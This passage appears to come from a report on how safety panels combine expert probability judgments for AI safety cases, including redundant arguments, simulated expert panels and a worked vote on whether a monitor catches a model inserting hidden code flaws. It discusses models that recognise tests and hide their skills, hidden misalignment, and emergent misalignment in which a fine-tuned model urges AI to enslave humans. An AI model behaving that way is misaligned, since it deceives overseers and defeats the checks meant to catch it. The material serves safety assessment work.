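Estimating the actual links between the parts would take a lot of work, since seven parts form 21 pairs. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is rarely justified.

Assuming independence is at least cautious in a safety case, but it understates the risk when the parts are steps in an attack. If an attacker has to complete five steps and has a 50% chance at each, independence gives an overall chance of about 3%. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, as Jackson and colleagues note. If success at one step always went with success at the others, the attacker's overall chance would be 50%. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking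 experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did.

Multiplying also treats every part as necessary, but if monitoring took two days and the update took three, the developer could still take the model offline in time. And because each extra uncertain claim lowers the total, a developer could get a higher total just by writing a vaguer safety case. A chair therefore shouldn't compare totals from cases with different numbers of parts.

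The result also isn't the probability that the system is safe. When Barrett and colleagues tried illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, with some doubt about the other four, the product was about 20%, so the argument probably fails to establish the seven-day promise. But the developer might still keep the promise, and the model might do no harm even if the developer didn't.

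### Several arguments for the same claim

Confidence can rise much faster when a claim has more than one argument behind it. Suppose one argument is that a model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack, and another is that safeguards would block the attempt. Either would be enough. If the arguments hold up with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

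$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of establishing a safety claim, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them does. A second argument also lowers the confidence the panel needs in each part of an argument. If each argument has seven independent parts that must all hold, reaching 95% confidence in the claim takes 99.3% confidence in each part with one argument, but 96.4% with two. This allows about five times as much doubt about each part.

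Combined confidence is lower when the arguments share a weakness. Suppose half of each argument's 20% doubt comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, for example by hiding its skills in one test and avoiding challenging the safeguards in another. The combined confidence then falls from 96% to 89%. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest combining arguments that rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

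In its *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. It gives four reasons. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

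Whether four weaker reasons add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each figure is the probability that one reason alone would imply, starting from even odds. If the four reasons are independent, the combined probability is 1.8%. If they all rest on the same underlying evidence, it stays at about 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could undermine at least two of the reasons at once. A panel should ask for numbers instead of words, and then ask which single discovery would weaken several reasons together.

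### Private estimates from people and simulated experts

Once the parts are clear, each expert should estimate them privately. Murray and colleagues did this in two rounds, using the IDEA protocol. They split ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Each factor needed an estimate for each of five levels of AI skill, which made 50 estimates in all, each with an interval and a reason. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

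The nine experts differed widely in how consistently they gave wider intervals when their best guesses were far from the group mean. Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert in that position should usually be less sure, because the others are also well informed. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the interval's width and the best guess's distance from the group mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8.

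This correlation would be a poor way to weight experts. Murray and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure calibration, since all nine experts could be far from the truth. A confident expert who alone had the right answer would score badly. Units could also inflate the correlation. Widths and distances are both large for a factor counted in hundreds of attackers and both small for a probability, so unless the researchers put the factors on a common scale, even an expert who ignored the group would show some correlation. A chair could still treat a narrow interval far from the group mean as a reason to ask that expert what the others have missed.

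Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

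The simulated experts were also more confident than the people, especially about more capable AI, which made the people less confident. They sometimes expected an AI system that could do harder tasks to help attackers less than one that could do only easier tasks, although the prompt specified that the stronger system could do both. If the chair weighted everyone by the inverse of their variance, a simulated expert with intervals half as wide as a person's would count four times as much. Five experts simulated by one model also probably share most of their errors, as the AI judges in the previous section did.

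Barrett and colleagues favour simulated panels partly because anyone can rerun them and inspect the reasoning. That is an advantage over a private meeting of experts, but a simulated panel can repeat the same mistake on every run. Another problem arises when a model assesses itself. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and that review would be least trustworthy if Claude were misaligned in the way the report considers.

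### Choosing people by their expertise

Some panels ask people to judge only the topics they say they know, which amounts to confidence weighting with weights of 1 or 0. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round study of 272 experts. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They then saw one another's anonymized answers and reasons and could revise their own. Between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 AI risks.

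On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe will occur. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 85%. But the experts never estimated a combined chance, and the risks are probably correlated.

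The study's selection of experts might have raised the estimates, because people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it, claim expertise in it and answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that risk specialists may be less well calibrated than proven forecasters. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe, and they disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

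Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a related pattern among 111 AI experts. Those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. When asked to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27.

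Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help, which assumes that knowledge leads to concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the concern could come first. The survey can't settle which comes first, because only about one in ten people who received it answered, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme where Field did the research.

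The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts. Weighting by knowledge of safety theory would move the panel towards concern, while weighting by knowledge of machine learning would probably move it the other way. Both kinds of knowledge seem relevant, so the chair's choice of which one to count could decide the result.

### A result that surprised the experts

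Experts can also all miss the same thing. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment.

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The experiments must have come before this survey, because the list included their results, but Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes the survey as pre-registered and conducted before the experiments.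 Owain Evans, a member of the team, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that no theory he knew of had predicted the effect.

The survey is useful mainly because it recorded opinions before the results were public. Afterward, some people on Twitter wrote that they had expected the results. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them had not. A safety panel should likewise keep dated copies of its private answers and the reasons for them.

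But we can't learn much about confidence from the survey. It measured surprise, and a detail such as a model bringing up Hitler would surprise even someone who expected some kind of bad behaviour. We also can't tell from accounts of the survey whether the most confident researchers were the most mistaken. Asking for a probability would have been more informative, such as the probability that a model trained on insecure code would give harmful answers to at least 5% of unrelated questions.

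*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the Brier score to test predictions of misalignment made from training data. Its 426 cases each combine a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour. Experiments like this could provide safety panels with questions that have known answers. A chair could give experts a few dozen such cases before asking about the disputed claim. But experts who score well on these cases might not be good at judging whether a company's monitoring works.

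### Five experts and one acceptance line

Suppose a developer wants its model to change internal code without a person checking each change. The developer claims that its monitoring system will catch at least nine in ten attempts by the model to insert a hidden flaw. Five experts on a panel privately give this claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The panel has agreed to approve the plan if the combined probability is at least 0.75.

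| Rule | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.72 | Refuse |
| Median | 0.85 | Approve |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.78 | Approve |
| Weighted by confidence of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.79 | Approve |
| Same confidence, weights from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.745 | Refuse |
| Weighted by confidence of 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 0.63 | Refuse |

The experts' opinions of the claim are the same in every row; only their confidence differs. If the supporters are surer, the confidence-weighted mean is high enough to approve the plan. If the sceptics are surer, it falls further below the acceptance line than the plain mean does. The plain mean is a weak basis for refusing the plan. If the five are a random sample of the available experts, its standard error is about 0.12, four times the distance between the mean and the line. Without the lowest answer, the mean would be 0.83, which is above the line.

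There is a reasonable case for letting confidence settle the disagreement. Perhaps the three supporters ran the monitoring tests themselves, while the expert who said 0.30 read only a summary and reported a confidence of 2 for that reason. Equal weighting would then count a judgment based on the summary as much as one based on the tests, and ignore the sceptic's own low confidence. In the city quizzes described earlier, people were right more often on the questions they felt surer about. If nobody on the panel has a record on similar claims, the chair has little else to go on.

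The case against seems stronger to a chair who can't check any of this. The three supporters may be sure because they all saw the same flattering test, or because they work for the developer. As noted earlier, people also feel surer of popular answers, and weighting a probability by confidence may count that confidence twice. The sceptic could also bluff by reporting a confidence of 4 instead of 2, which would turn the approval in the first confidence pattern into a refusal.

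The chair can do better by asking why the experts disagree. Suppose the sceptic answers that the developer tested the monitor only on flaws written by another AI model, and that the monitor had seen very similar flaws in training. Someone can check that in a day or two. If it is true, the supporters should lower their estimates, however sure they were, and if it is false, the sceptic should raise theirs. The confidence grades help the chair decide whom to question first.

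If the panel has to decide before anyone can check the claim, it could approve only if every rule it chose in advance leads to approval. This resembles Shaffer and Voicu's use of the lowest of several estimates, and it suits decisions where a wrong approval would do more harm than a wrong refusal. However, a sceptic who exaggerates can block a safe plan, so the panel should treat a refusal as provisional and name the test result that would reverse it.

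### Reporting the spread and the reasons

A panel should report its reasons even when everyone agrees. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

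Anthropic's argument that the risk was low relied on three claims: its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. A form with only the question "Is the risk low?" would have recorded full agreement between the company and its reviewers, even though the reviewers relied mostly on one of these claims.

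Reviewers' reasons for their confidence matter when the next model is trained. Suppose two reviewers each give a system a 95% chance of being safe, one because it is too weak to do much damage and the other because its safeguards work. After a large jump in capability, the first might drop to 60% while the second stays at 95%. A reader who saw only their 95% average could not have anticipated this. An approval that depends on weak capabilities should therefore expire when the developer trains a stronger model. Anthropic had already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals.

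Readers also need to know what evidence the panel couldn't show them. In its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. With these disclosures, outsiders can see which conclusions they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the hidden evidence.

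A short published record for the monitoring claim could read: "Five experts gave probabilities from 0.30 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.72. The rules we chose gave conflicting results, so we have not approved the plan. The main dispute is whether the test flaws were too similar to the monitor's training data. Two of the five work for the developer, and only they have seen the full test results. We will vote again after an outside team tests the monitor on flaws written by people."
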